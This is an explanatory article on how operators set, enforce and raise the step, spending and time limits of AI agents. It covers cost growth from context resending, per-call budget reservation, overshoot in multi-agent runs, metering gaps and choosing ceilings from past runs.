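# Raising an AI agent's step, spending and time limits while it runs

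## What an agent's limits are and what raising them changes

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it gives a final answer or something stops it. Each pass of the loop is a step, and one attempt at a task is a run. The software, called the harness, carries out the actions and tracks the steps, money and time used.

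Nothing in the loop guarantees that it ends, so the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent) can limit how many steps a run may take, how much it may use or spend, and how long it may last. In the toolkit that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents, the step and dollar limits are both off by default, so the operator has to set them. Some runs will reach a limit before the task is finished, and the operator then has to leave the run stopped or raise the limit.

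### One short run, and where the counting happens

Anthropic describes an example run that starts with the instruction to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first step, the model issues the test command, the harness runs it, and three tests fail. In the second, the model reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it only reports the fix, and the loop ends because the reply contains no action.

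Tools differ in how they count steps. This run made four model calls. Anthropic's limit counts only steps that use a tool, so it would count three, and a limit of two would have stopped the run before the edit. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software counts every model call, according to the institute's *Setting Limits*, so it would count four. It also has a separate limit on messages, and one call often produces several messages. An operator who copies a limit of 30 from one harness to another may therefore be limiting something different.

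Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers meter use, and the harness can total them after every call. Money follows from tokens and prices, and the prices vary a lot by kind. In the price list that Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, used for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 4.8 models, a million tokens of output cost $25, a million tokens of new input $5, and a million tokens of input that the provider still holds in a cache $0.50. A plain token limit treats all three alike. (UK AISI's software lets the operator write a formula instead, for example one that counts input at a tenth.)

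A time limit can count either elapsed time or working time, which in UK AISI's version excludes time spent waiting for a person's approval or for a busy model service. A run can also take a long time without spending much money, since a slow test suite can run for an hour and use almost no tokens. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tool calls longer than a minute made up about 4% of all calls but 85% of the total tool time.

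### What an increase buys

Raising the step limit lets the agent take more actions, some of which can't be undone. In the auth.ts run, only the third step edited a file, but ten more steps could bring ten more edits, deletions or emails, and a refund wouldn't reverse them. Raising the spending limit increases the possible loss, because the operator pays for the tokens even if the run fails. Raising the time limit can delay the result and lengthen the period in which somebody has to watch the run, or at least be reachable.

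There is only weak evidence that giving an agent more steps, money and time makes it more likely to succeed. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each, and ranked the four attempts by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive attempts contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. These results are a reason not to treat high spending as a sign of progress. They are correlations, though, and an attempt may be expensive because it was already going badly, so they don't establish what happens when an operator extends a particular run.

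The spending discussed so far is what the operator pays for the model's own work, but an agent that can buy things also spends money on purchases. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, mainly tokens, from an external budget of money, time and inventory that the agent's actions commit. In one of its test environments, the agent runs a warehouse for 24 simulated weeks, making purchasing and allocation decisions in twelve turns. A turn like that could cost cents in tokens and commit thousands of dollars to stock.

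A harness that counts dollars will often miss an agent's purchases. Docker, which makes software for running programs, including agents, in isolation, describes a cost limit in *Budget* that counts only model responses the harness can price. A $5 limit of this sort doesn't restrict what an agent can spend on a company card. Purchases need a separate limit in the payment or purchasing system, and raising one limit should not change the other.

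### Why the first limit is often wrong

The operator sets the first limit before anyone knows how long the task is. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions of everyday coding-agent use from 43 developers and priced each request (one instruction and all the steps that followed from it). The median request cost $0.33, the mean was $1.01, and one request in a hundred cost more than $9.33. A limit of $2.44, about seven times the median, would have cut off a tenth of requests. The dollar figures reflect these developers' habits on two products and won't apply to other settings, but a few requests will probably cost far more than most there too.

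How hard a task looks beforehand only modestly predicts how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between token use and experts' estimates of how long each issue would take a professional developer. About 6.7% of the issues that experts had rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Even on the same issue with the same model, the most expensive of four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as much in extreme cases. Agents also predict their own use poorly, and mostly underestimate it.

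Cost also builds up within a run because a language model keeps no memory between calls. At each step the harness resends the whole history, including the instructions, earlier actions, and every file and test result so far. This history, called the context, grows as the run goes on. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, acknowledges that the data his company's coding agent sends grows with the square of the conversation's length.

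A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task, and each step adds 1,800 tokens, of which the model writes 500. (The 1,800 is realistic: in steps where the context grew, Zhu and colleagues found average growth of 1,719 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,838 for OpenAI's Codex.) The call at step *k* then reads 20,000 + 1,800(*k* − 1) tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads in total

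20,000*n* + 900*n*(*n* − 1).

The second term is the one that matters, because it roughly quadruples whenever *n* doubles. At the Opus prices above, plus the $6.25 per million that Anthropic charges for putting new text into the cache, the totals are:

| Steps | Input tokens in total | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 3.2 million | $2.85 | $16.65 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $7.84 | $55.80 |
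| 200 | 39.8 million | $24.58 | $201.60 |

The first 50 steps cost $2.85 and the next 50 cost about $5.00. An approver who assumes the second 50 will cost the same as the first will therefore approve about 75% more spending than they expect.

Caching makes a long session much cheaper, but the cost still grows faster than the conversation's length. Bolin points out that when the cache works, the model's computation grows only in proportion to that length. However, the provider still charges for every cached token each time the model reads it. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues priced, re-reading cached context made up 59.5% of the cost, and the model's output made up 11.2%.

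Harnesses also use compaction, which replaces older history with a summary when the context nears the largest size the model accepts. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of such methods, notes that a compaction threshold limits the size of the context in a single call but not the total over the run. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive compaction. If a raised limit carries a run past that point, the agent may therefore take the extra steps without the operator's original "don't touch the payments code" in its context.

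### Raising a limit that isn't the one in the way

A run usually has several limits at once, and the first one it reaches stops it. The run in the table has limits of 50 steps and $4. At step 50 it has spent $2.85. The approver doubles the step limit to 100 but leaves the spending limit at $4. The run crosses $4 during step 64, so it uses only 14 of the 50 added steps.

The approver may not control the limit that is blocking the run. Providers restrict how fast a customer may send requests, and Anthropic tells administrators that raising a spend limit does not clear a rate limit. A single command may also have its own timeout. Anyone deciding on an increase needs to know which limit the run reached and how much room is left under the others. Docker's stop message identifies the limit reached by giving the exact setting, the amount used and the amount allowed.

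### Warning, pause and stop

A limit can trigger three different responses, and products use the same words for all of them.

A warning does not stop the run. Docker's display shows spending against each limit, turning amber well before the limit and red just before it, but this is useful only if somebody is watching.

A pause stops the run so that it can continue later. Under Anthropic's *Session budgets*, a feature of its hosted agent service, a session goes idle when it reaches its budget. Its files, tool state and conversation stay intact, and it resumes from the same place once someone raises or removes the budget.

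A final stop ends the run with no offer to continue, which makes the limit a strict ceiling that nobody can raise during the run. Docker's budgets work this way. According to Docker, the operator set the number deliberately, so changing it should require editing the configuration rather than answering a dialog box. When an agent reaches its step limit, however, the same product asks the user whether to continue.

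Whether a limit pauses a run or stops it for good depends on who holds the saved state. In Anthropic's toolkit, a run that reaches its step limit ends with an error, but a program can use the session number recorded by the harness to resume the run with its full context and a higher limit. An auditor checking whether the limit is binding should ask who can resume the run this way.

Pausing can also cost money, because the cache can expire while the agent waits. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came after the agent had waited for a person. If the run in the table pauses at step 50 and the approver answers after the cache has expired, the next call's input costs about 69 cents instead of 7.

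### Three schemes and two errors

Operators can combine these parts in three main ways.

- With a fixed ceiling, the operator chooses a number before the run, the harness stops the run there, and nobody can raise it until the run is over.
- With a person's approval of each increase, the run pauses at its limit and goes on only if an approver, someone with the authority to decide, grants more.
- With automatic increases up to a bound, the harness grants more by a rule that the operator wrote in advance, until the total reaches a set amount, and beyond that amount only a person can grant more.

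GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes software that sends an event when a session uses up its budget, and a user must then make a decision before work continues.

Each scheme can fail in two ways. A false stop ends a run that would have finished and been worth the resources it used. A runaway run keeps consuming resources without getting closer to finishing, as in many of the 63 confirmed overruns that *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues. Tighter limits cause more false stops and fewer runaway runs.

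Lin and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off. They recorded complete runs, then asked the model at each turn whether the task was still achievable, and worked out what would have happened if the harness had stopped at the first "impossible". With GPT-5.2 Instant this rule would have saved 64% of the tokens in failed runs, and it wrongly condemned 6.6% of the points they checked in successful ones. With Claude Opus 4.7 it saved 28% and wrongly condemned 2.2%. The exchange rate isn't fixed, though: Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 56% at a rate of 2.8%, so a better judgement of progress can reduce both errors at once. (Their categories don't quite match the two errors here. They count any success as worth having, whatever it cost.)

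Stopping a run too early and extending one that is stuck waste money in different ways. Suppose the run in the table stops at step 50 and needed 60. Ten more steps would have cost $0.82, whereas a new attempt of the same length costs $3.67, and the operator still doesn't have the result. Now suppose the agent is repeating itself without making progress. Granting 50 more steps costs $5.00 and produces nothing, and at step 100 the operator faces the same decision again, with the next 50 steps costing about $7.25.

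## Measuring use and making a limit hold

An approver who refuses an increase expects the run to stop at its current limit. If the harness doesn't enforce that limit, the agent can keep spending whatever the approver decides. So an operator should check that the current limit is enforced before deciding who may raise it.

A step limit is easy to enforce because the harness can count steps exactly and, if the limit is 50, stop before step 51. A spending limit is harder because the price of a model call depends on how much the model writes, which the provider reports only after the call ends. Ye and Tan (2026) conclude in *Agent Contracts* that a harness can't prevent a single expensive call from exceeding the budget and can only prevent the calls after it. However, the harness can limit the length of the reply in advance, which sets a maximum price for each call.

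### Reserving money before each call

A harness can use that highest price to keep a run inside its limit. Before each model call, it does the following:

1. It works out the most the call could cost, from the length of the input, the longest reply it will accept and the provider's prices.
2. It adds this amount to what the run has already spent and to the amounts it is holding for calls still in progress. If the sum exceeds the limit, it refuses the call.
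3. Otherwise it records the amount as reserved and sends the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual use, the harness replaces the reservation with the real charge and frees the difference.

The harness sends a call only if *S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *L*, where *S* is settled spending, *R* is open reservations, *r* is the new call's reservation and *L* is the limit. If no call costs more than its reservation, settling a call can lower *S* + *R* but never raise it, so the total stays within *L* and the run has no overshoot (use beyond the limit before the limit takes effect).

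The run in the earlier cost table, for example, has a $4 limit. Suppose the harness accepts replies of up to 8,000 tokens, which cost at most 20 cents each. After step 61, the run has spent $3.76. The input for step 62 costs 7.5 cents, so the harness has to reserve 27.5 cents, which would bring the total to just over $4.03. It refuses the call, and 24 cents of the limit go unspent.

That calculation assumes the run's history is still cached. A more cautious harness reserves enough for a cache miss and would block step 54 with only $3.09 spent. A typical reply in this run costs just over one cent, so nearly all of the reserved money would have gone unspent.

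Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, built a software library around this procedure and, in *Token Budgets*, measured how much more money it reserved than each call used. Over 5,190 calls, the default estimate reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. An estimate that adjusted itself during use lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly before each call lowered it to nearly 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. In a live trial with a five-cent limit, the harness served 22 of 40 small tasks, refused the other 18, and spent just over four cents. The remaining money would have covered about five more tasks of average size.

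A run under this scheme may ask for an increase while it still has money left. An approver who sees only "limit reached" could easily grant too much. It helps to show the approver what the run has spent, what the harness is holding in reserve and what the next call might cost.

A harness also needs a rule for what to charge when a call's outcome is unknown, perhaps because the connection dropped or the machine crashed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that writes each reservation to permanent storage before the call goes out. The runtime releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the call may have started and no better figure exists, it charges the maximum. This will sometimes overcharge the run, but charging nothing would let an agent time out repeatedly at the operator's expense without ever nearing its limit.

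Zhang also distinguishes reserving money for an operation from checking that it would fit within the limit. A check alone doesn't set the money aside, so a second agent can pass the same check a moment later and spend the same money.

### Checking only what the run has already spent

Many products skip the reservation. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* documents a gateway that passes agents' calls to model providers. The gateway adds the cost of each successful call to the session's total and compares that total with the limit before the next call. Its sample error message shows a session that had spent $5.0032 against a $5.00 limit.

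Under this rule, the example run may start step 64, because its recorded spending is $3.93. It finishes at $4.02, and few people would mind going two cents over the limit. But the gateway would have let the step start no matter how much it was going to cost. If the model had written 8,000 tokens instead of 500, the run would have finished at $4.21.

The possible overshoot grows with the number of calls in progress at once. Suppose *m* threads (lines of work, such as sub-agents, that make their own calls) each make one call at a time, and no call costs more than *c*. Consider the last call that the harness lets through. Recorded spending has not yet passed *L*. The harness hasn't yet recorded the calls in progress, of which there are at most *m* including the new one, and each adds at most *c*. The final total is therefore at most

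*L* + *mc*.

A run with one thread can exceed its limit by the cost of one call. With eight threads and calls of up to 28 cents each, a run with a $4 limit could spend $6.24. Anthropic gives the same bound, one request per thread, for its session budgets. In its example, a session with a 50-cent budget pauses at 53 cents.

The bound is useful only if *c* is small and the operator knows its value. For time, *c* can be very large, because Docker checks its limits between steps and does not interrupt a tool that has already started. A test suite that takes an hour will run to the end under a ten-minute limit unless the tool has its own timeout.

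Khan compared the two approaches on an agent caught in a retry loop, with a limit of two cents. Reservation kept all 30 trials within the limit. Step limits in three agent frameworks, a callback that added up costs, and LiteLLM's check after each call overshot it in every trial. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because Khan set the model's randomness to zero, which made the 30 trials nearly one trial repeated, and because two cents pays for so few calls that one extra call makes a large difference. A further 160 runs, across four randomness settings and two models, are better evidence, and reservation never overshot in those either.

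Step limits did worst. In a related comparison with a spending limit of about half a cent, runs that had only a step limit exceeded that amount by up to 1,395%. Step limits don't count money, so this is hardly a fault in them, but operators sometimes rely on them to control cost.

Reservation also depends on a good estimate. A Python simulation of Khan's procedure used a cruder estimate and overspent on two of three providers. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the good estimate did as well as the full library.

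### A catalogue of overruns

Khan catalogued 63 confirmed overruns that happened outside such tests. Khan selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about overspending in their public trackers. Searching the trackers for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit" gave 167 candidates. Khan kept 110 of them, from 21 projects: the 63 overruns, 28 cases where a maintainer acknowledged a gap, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases. The largest loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150.

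The breakdown by mechanism covers all 110 entries, so it does not describe the 63 incidents alone.

| Mechanism | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growth of the context | 13 |
| Growth of storage | 13 |
| No budget feature in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the framework silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that multiply costs | 6 |

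A second person coded the entries without seeing the first set of codes. Khan reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 for the type of case (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This high agreement gives only indirect support to the count of 63 incidents, because Khan compiled that group separately and the labels don't reproduce it (they class 82 entries as bugs).

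Kappa for the mechanisms was only 0.44, and the coders could reliably identify just two of them, cost visibility and media. The paper also contradicts itself, since one passage states that nobody coded the mechanisms a second time. The table is a reasonable list of things to test for, but it does not establish that retry loops are twice as common as context growth.

The catalogue also can't show how often agents overrun their budgets, because Khan chose projects partly for having reported the problem, and no one counted the runs that went well. It does establish that similar failures recur in frameworks built by different teams. A second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without using the budget keywords, supports this. Khan found qualifying issues in 12 of them, although only one person coded that sample. All of this comes from a single preprint, whose author also wrote the library that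 the catalogue is meant to motivate.

### Several agents under one limit

When an agent starts sub-agents, the operator has to decide what the limit applies to. Giving each sub-agent its own copy of the limit is the worst choice, because an agent could get more money by starting more sub-agents. Five sub-agents with a $4 limit each can spend $20. Docker avoids this by making all agents that use the same named budget share it. Anthropic likewise has one budget for all of a session's threads and no separate limits within it.

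A shared budget needs a lock so that only one agent at a time can check the balance and reserve from it. Khan tested what happens without a lock, using three sub-agents that started together. The amounts below are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23 and needed a reservation of 31, except in the last row, where a much shorter prompt cost 1.

| Version | Limit | Sub-agents that ran | Mean spending | Trials over the limit |
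| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared pot, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared pot, locked (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allowances (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate allowances (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared pot, locked (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost, so each saw the full balance and went ahead. As in the earlier test, the model's randomness was set to zero, so the result of 30 out of 30 demonstrates the fault but doesn't measure how often it would occur in real use. The fault causes overspending only when the three calls together cost more than the limit.

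In the Rust version with separate allowances, the compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or spends from one after dividing it, so the protection doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to use the lock. The table doesn't show this advantage. Most of the frameworks in Khan's catalogue use Python, which has no such check.

Separate allowances also have a drawback. With a limit of 60, each sub-agent received 20, which was less than it needed to reserve, so none of them did any work. The same 60 in a single locked pot was enough for one sub-agent. An operator who divides a budget finely may get requests for increases from sub-agents while money sits unused elsewhere in the same run.

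Ye and Tan try to deal with this by moving budget between agents. Their conservation rule requires the agents' combined use of each resource to stay within the whole system's budget *B*. A coordinator first sets aside a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest equally or by the expected difficulty of each agent's part. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a pool for the others. The pool can then often cover a sub-agent's request without an increase for the whole run.

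Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. They found no violations, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the total. An agent could still use more than its allowance. In one trial, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Ye and Tan count this as successful enforcement, and the monitor did stop the agent, but only after it had exceeded its allowance by 40%. Even a reserve of 15% of the pipeline's 100,000-token total would not have covered the extra 16,000 tokens.

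Their best-known figure, a 90% cut in tokens, comes from a different experiment and has little to do with whether a limit holds. Pairs of agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. One version had limits of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and its prompts kept the agents informed about both. The other had no token limit and allowed up to six rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of problems solved fell from 42 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the average limited run used only 7% of its token allowance, the savings probably came from the prompts and the limit on rounds.

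An operator can also check the allowances before the run starts. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) describe software that checks the whole tree of agents before the first model call in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*. Each parent's own use plus its children's allowances must fit within the parent's budget, separately for iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. They prove that total use then stays within the budget at the top of the tree, provided that every tool uses a fixed, known amount of each resource. If those amounts vary, the guarantee covers only expected use.

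The paper's own example shows how easy it is to leave something out. The coordinating agent has 30 iterations and 100 tool calls, but the allowances of its three sub-agents add up to exactly 30 and 100, so under the paper's rule the coordinator has none left for its own work.

Subtracting each allowance from the parent's budget keeps the total fixed, as long as the software rejects bad amounts. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library for controlling what agents may do that failed to do this. When an agent hands over work, the library moves part of its budget to the child agent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 50,000 tokens that handed over −10,000 would have ended up with 60,000, an increase nobody had approved. The two budgets would still have added up to 50,000, so a check on the sum alone would have passed. Version 0.0.3 also let runs continue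 after their dollar budget had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in version 0.0.4.

Agent libOS also counts each operation against the budgets of the agent that performs it and every agent above it, so a sub-agent can't exceed its parent's budget even if its own allowance is wrong.

### What the meter misses

All of these methods assume that the harness counts everything. Often it doesn't.

Some models have no known price, such as a model on the operator's own server. Docker leaves them out of its cost limit but displays a warning and lets the operator enter a price by hand. Anthropic refuses to create a session with a budget if any of its models lacks a list price. If an unpriced model comes into use later, the session can pause. Anthropic then rejects any new amount, so the operator can continue only by removing the budget altogether.

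Some models write long internal reasoning that the provider bills for but doesn't return. According to Khan, this reasoning can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible reply, and the usual limit on reply length doesn't restrict it. If so, a reservation based on that limit is too small. Providers define these settings differently, so the operator should check whether the reply limit includes reasoning, and set a separate reasoning limit where the provider offers one.

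The provider's report of a call's use can also be wrong or absent. If the harness cancels a reply halfway through, the final usage figure may never arrive. Khan found four issues involving missing or incorrect usage data in one framework, Pydantic AI, then simulated the effect on a harness that reserves money before each call. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 simulated sessions went over their limit, and the average overrun across all 1,000 was 14%. When it reported a fifth of the cost, every session went over, by an average of 138%.

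Correcting the harness's total against the provider's billing records reduces the overshoot. With a correction after every third call, 593 of the 1,000 sessions still overshot in the one-fifth case, but the average excess fell to 23%. The simulation assumes that billing data arrives within a few calls. If it arrives hours later, a short run will end before the first correction, and the operator can only use the data to set a safer margin for later runs.

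A counter can also fail to cover the whole run. LiteLLM attaches spending to a session number that the caller supplies, so a harness that generates a new number for each sub-agent gives each one a fresh budget. LiteLLM can refuse calls that have no session number, but the operator has to turn that on. Its session counters also expire after an hour by default. If a counter expires while the run is still going or waiting for an approver, recorded spending goes back to zero and the agent has its whole allowance again.

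An auditor can test for most of this cheaply by setting a limit of a few cents, starting several sub-agents at once, canceling one reply midway, leaving the run idle until the counter expires, and then resuming it. The provider's bill will show how far the run exceeded its limit.

### Working time and clock time

The usual mistake in measuring time is to include time when the agent isn't working. Docker's time limit applies only to working time, which it defines as the total duration of the agents' steps. According to its documentation, a limit on clock time could expire while the user was on a coffee break, and the next message would then stop the run before the agent had done anything. The same could happen while a run waits for somebody to approve an increase.

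Even working time has more than one definition. Suppose three sub-agents work in parallel for ten minutes, and the run then waits 40 minutes for a person to answer. The clock shows 50 minutes. Docker adds up the three agents' time, as do Talluri and colleagues, which gives 30. Anthropic counts overlapping activity once when it prices a session's running time, which gives 10.

Which of these to limit depends on what the operator is worried about. The agents' combined time roughly indicates how much work they are doing, and so how much they cost. If a result has to be ready by five o'clock, the limit has to be on clock time, including time spent waiting for the approver. An operator who cares about both needs two limits, and an approver who adds "20 minutes" should know which one is changing.

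### Several layers, outside the agent's loop

No single counter is reliable enough to depend on alone, so it is better to use more than one. AWS's guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, for each task and for each day. The cycle limit catches a single runaway loop, the task limit catches a request whose cycles add up to too much, and the daily limit catches sustained heavy use across many tasks. AWS also recommends separate limits on tool calls and context growth.

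AWS recommends that the harness apply these limits before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. This is good advice, but it doesn't specify what the harness should compare with the limit. LiteLLM also checks before each call, but it can still overshoot because it counts only past spending. To prevent overshoot, an operator has to specify that the harness reserve budget for each call before making it.

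For heavy but normal use, AWS suggests throttling, which means slowing the rate of calls as a daily budget runs low. It reserves hard stops for individual sessions that have gone wrong. Throttling gives somebody more time to notice a runaway run, though it won't make that run productive. It also works badly with a limit on clock time, because a run can use up its time waiting to make the next call.

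The guidance also puts enforcement outside the agent's control loop, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the agent can't exceed its budget even if text it reads manipulates the model. Ye and Tan similarly distinguish telling an agent how much it has left, which it may ignore, from having separate software halt it. The separation only works if the agent also lacks permission to change the gateway's settings. Spending limits set by the provider are even further from the agent's control. Khan considers them stronger than anything on the operator's side because the operator's code can't bypass them, but they usually cover a whole account or workspace and can't hold one agent to its share of a session's spending.

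AWS offers no measurements to support its advice, and it recommends its own products. But the case for layered limits doesn't depend on AWS, and it is particularly strong where people grant increases one at a time. Suppose an operator starts 20 runs a day with a limit of $4 each, or $80 in total. If approvers double the limit for all 20 runs, each decision may look reasonable, but the day's spending could reach $160. A daily limit of $100 would prevent that even if approvers granted every increase.

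## Fixed ceilings that stop the agent

A fixed ceiling is the simplest of the three schemes. Nobody has to be on call, and if the harness enforces the limit, the operator knows the most a run can cost. The hard part is choosing the number, because one ceiling has to suit tasks with very different costs.

### Choosing the ceiling from past runs

Take an illustrative set of 100 runs. Of these, 70 finish at a cost of $1, 15 at $3 and 5 at $8. The other 10 never finish, however much they spend. A finished task is worth $20 and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Each run costs either what it needs to finish or the ceiling, whichever is lower, so the operator can work out what any ceiling would have done:

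| Ceiling | Finished tasks | Spent on finished runs | Spent on stopped runs | Total cost | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 70 | $70 | $60 | $130 | $1,270 |
| $4 | 85 | $115 | $60 | $175 | $1,525 |
| $10 | 90 | $155 | $100 | $255 | $1,545 |

The lowest ceiling costs the least overall but gives the worst result. It wastes as much money on stopped runs as the $4 ceiling does, because it stops twice as many runs, each after half as much spending.

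A comparison of two ceilings only needs to include the runs that are unfinished at the lower one, and only what they spend beyond it. At $4, 15 runs are unfinished. Raising the ceiling to $10 lets five of them finish, which is worth $100. Those five cost another $4 each and the ten that still don't finish cost another $6 each, for a total of $80, so the higher ceiling yields a net gain of $20.

The $10 ceiling's $20 lead is small. The $4 ceiling would be better if a finished task were worth less than $16, or if 14 runs were hopeless instead of 10. Moving from $2 to $4 pays off whenever a finished task is worth more than $3. The operator can therefore be confident that $2 is too low, but not that $10 is better than $4.

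A sample of 100 runs is also too small to settle the closer question. With three $8 runs instead of five, the $4 ceiling would have been better by $12. If the true rate of $8 runs is 5%, about a quarter of 100-run samples will contain three or fewer.

On these records, the best ceiling is $8, with a net value of $1,565, because it stops the runs that would fail just as the last successful ones finish. A limit of exactly $8 would be too tight for future runs, since the next expensive one might need $8.50 and a harness that reserves money before each call stops a run slightly early. If the harness can overshoot its limit instead, an operator who can't afford more than $10 should set the limit somewhat below $10, as Docker advises.

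Records from runs that already had a ceiling can be misleading. Under a $4 ceiling, records of the same 100 runs would show that 15 were stopped, but not that five of those needed $4 more to finish. Cloudflare (2026), which sells a gateway that passes companies' requests to model providers, recommends starting with a high limit in monitoring mode and enforcing it only once usage patterns are clear. For a related feature, Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends running a representative sample of tasks with no budget, setting the first budget at the 99th percentile of tokens used per task, and then testing higher or lower budgets.

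When some runs never finish, the percentile depends on whether they are counted. Across all 100 runs in the example, the 99th percentile falls on a hopeless run, so the rule would return whatever limit stopped that run. Among the 90 finished runs, the 99th percentile is $8, which is a sensible place to start. The operator still has to do the calculation above, because a percentile doesn't reflect what a finished task is worth or how many runs are hopeless.

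Sampling with a ceiling of $20 per run would spend $200 on the ten hopeless runs, more than the $155 spent on all the successful ones. There is little reason to set the ceiling higher, since a run that needs more than $20 would lose money even if it finished.

### How much the same task varies

Some of the variation in cost is luck, and recent data give a rough idea of how much. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five real software tasks, with twelve descriptions of each task, three levels of reasoning effort and 15 repeats of every combination. Within a combination, the typical geometric standard deviation of cost was 1.34. If costs follow a lognormal distribution, about two-thirds of repeats cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount, and a ceiling at twice the typical cost would stop about one run in a hundred.

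This fits fairly well with the earlier finding by Bai and colleagues that the most expensive of four attempts costs about twice as much as the cheapest, since a spread of 1.34 implies a factor of about 1.8. It doesn't fit their extreme cases, where the factor was 30. Some tasks or models must vary far more in cost than Smékal's typical one, and a ceiling at twice the usual cost would stop more of those runs.

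The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so an operator should set the margin as a multiple of that average. One extra dollar is generous for a task that usually costs $1 but very little for one that usually costs $8.

Differences between tasks affect cost more than luck does. When Smékal predicted a new task's cost from the other four tasks alone, the median error was 161%. Adding one cheap trial run of the new task, at an average cost of 11 cents, cut the error to 36%. The method assumes that the relative costs of different settings are similar across tasks, so it takes those ratios from the other tasks and uses the trial run to estimate the new task's overall cost level.

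For example, average spending in the study rose from about 12 cents a run at low reasoning effort to 56 cents at the maximum, a factor of 4.8. If a trial run at low effort costs 20 cents, the predicted cost at maximum effort is about 96 cents. Smékal found that multiplying predictions by 1.9 covered the true cost in 90% of settings, which gives $1.82 in this example. Using ten trial runs instead of one lowered the multiplier only to 1.7, so most of the benefit comes from the first run.

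That $1.82 covers the average cost of a setting, but some runs cost more than the average, so the ceiling should be higher. The study used only five tasks and one model, so its method is more useful to copy than its numbers.

Its other results show when to recheck an old ceiling. Cutting a full task description to a short user story raised spending by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task, so a ceiling based on runs with detailed instructions may be too low for a colleague who types one sentence. Changing the reasoning effort can have an even larger effect on spending.

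These results are weak evidence about hopeless runs, because the agent solved four of Smékal's five tasks at least 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing 230 problems that all eight of their models solved with 100 that all eight failed. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suspect that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop. If so, the benefit of a ceiling depends on the model, and an operator who switches models should redo the calculation.

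### Docker's final stop

Docker offers to continue when an agent reaches its step limit, but not when it reaches its budget limit. Docker's reasoning is that raising a deliberately set limit should require editing the configuration file.

That is sensible because a dialog box appears when the task is half done and clicking yes is the quickest way to get a result. Editing a file takes longer, and the operator can restrict who may do it. The documentation doesn't explain why step limits are treated less strictly, but a plausible reason is that steps are a poor guide to cost, so many runs reach a step limit without anything having gone wrong.

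Editing the file also changes the limit for later runs with the same configuration. If someone raises it from $4 to $10 for one unusual task and forgets to change it back, every later task with that configuration can also spend up to $10.

The budget covers a whole session, including every message the user sends in it, but each new session starts with a new budget. A user who reaches a $4 limit can open another session and spend $4 more on the same task. An operator who wants to cap spending on the task needs something outside the sessions to add up their costs.

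Docker's evaluation tool also records a budget stop separately from the test result, and the stop doesn't turn a pass into a failure or count as an error. Anyone choosing a ceiling from past runs needs to know which runs hit it, because those might have finished with more money, whereas a run that gave up at $2 wouldn't have used a higher limit.

### The case for refusing every increase

In the example, a $4 ceiling stops five runs that would each have produced a $20 result for another $4. An argument from the economics of socialist state firms supports refusing the extra money even if the operator could recognise those five runs, although refusing would seem perverse.

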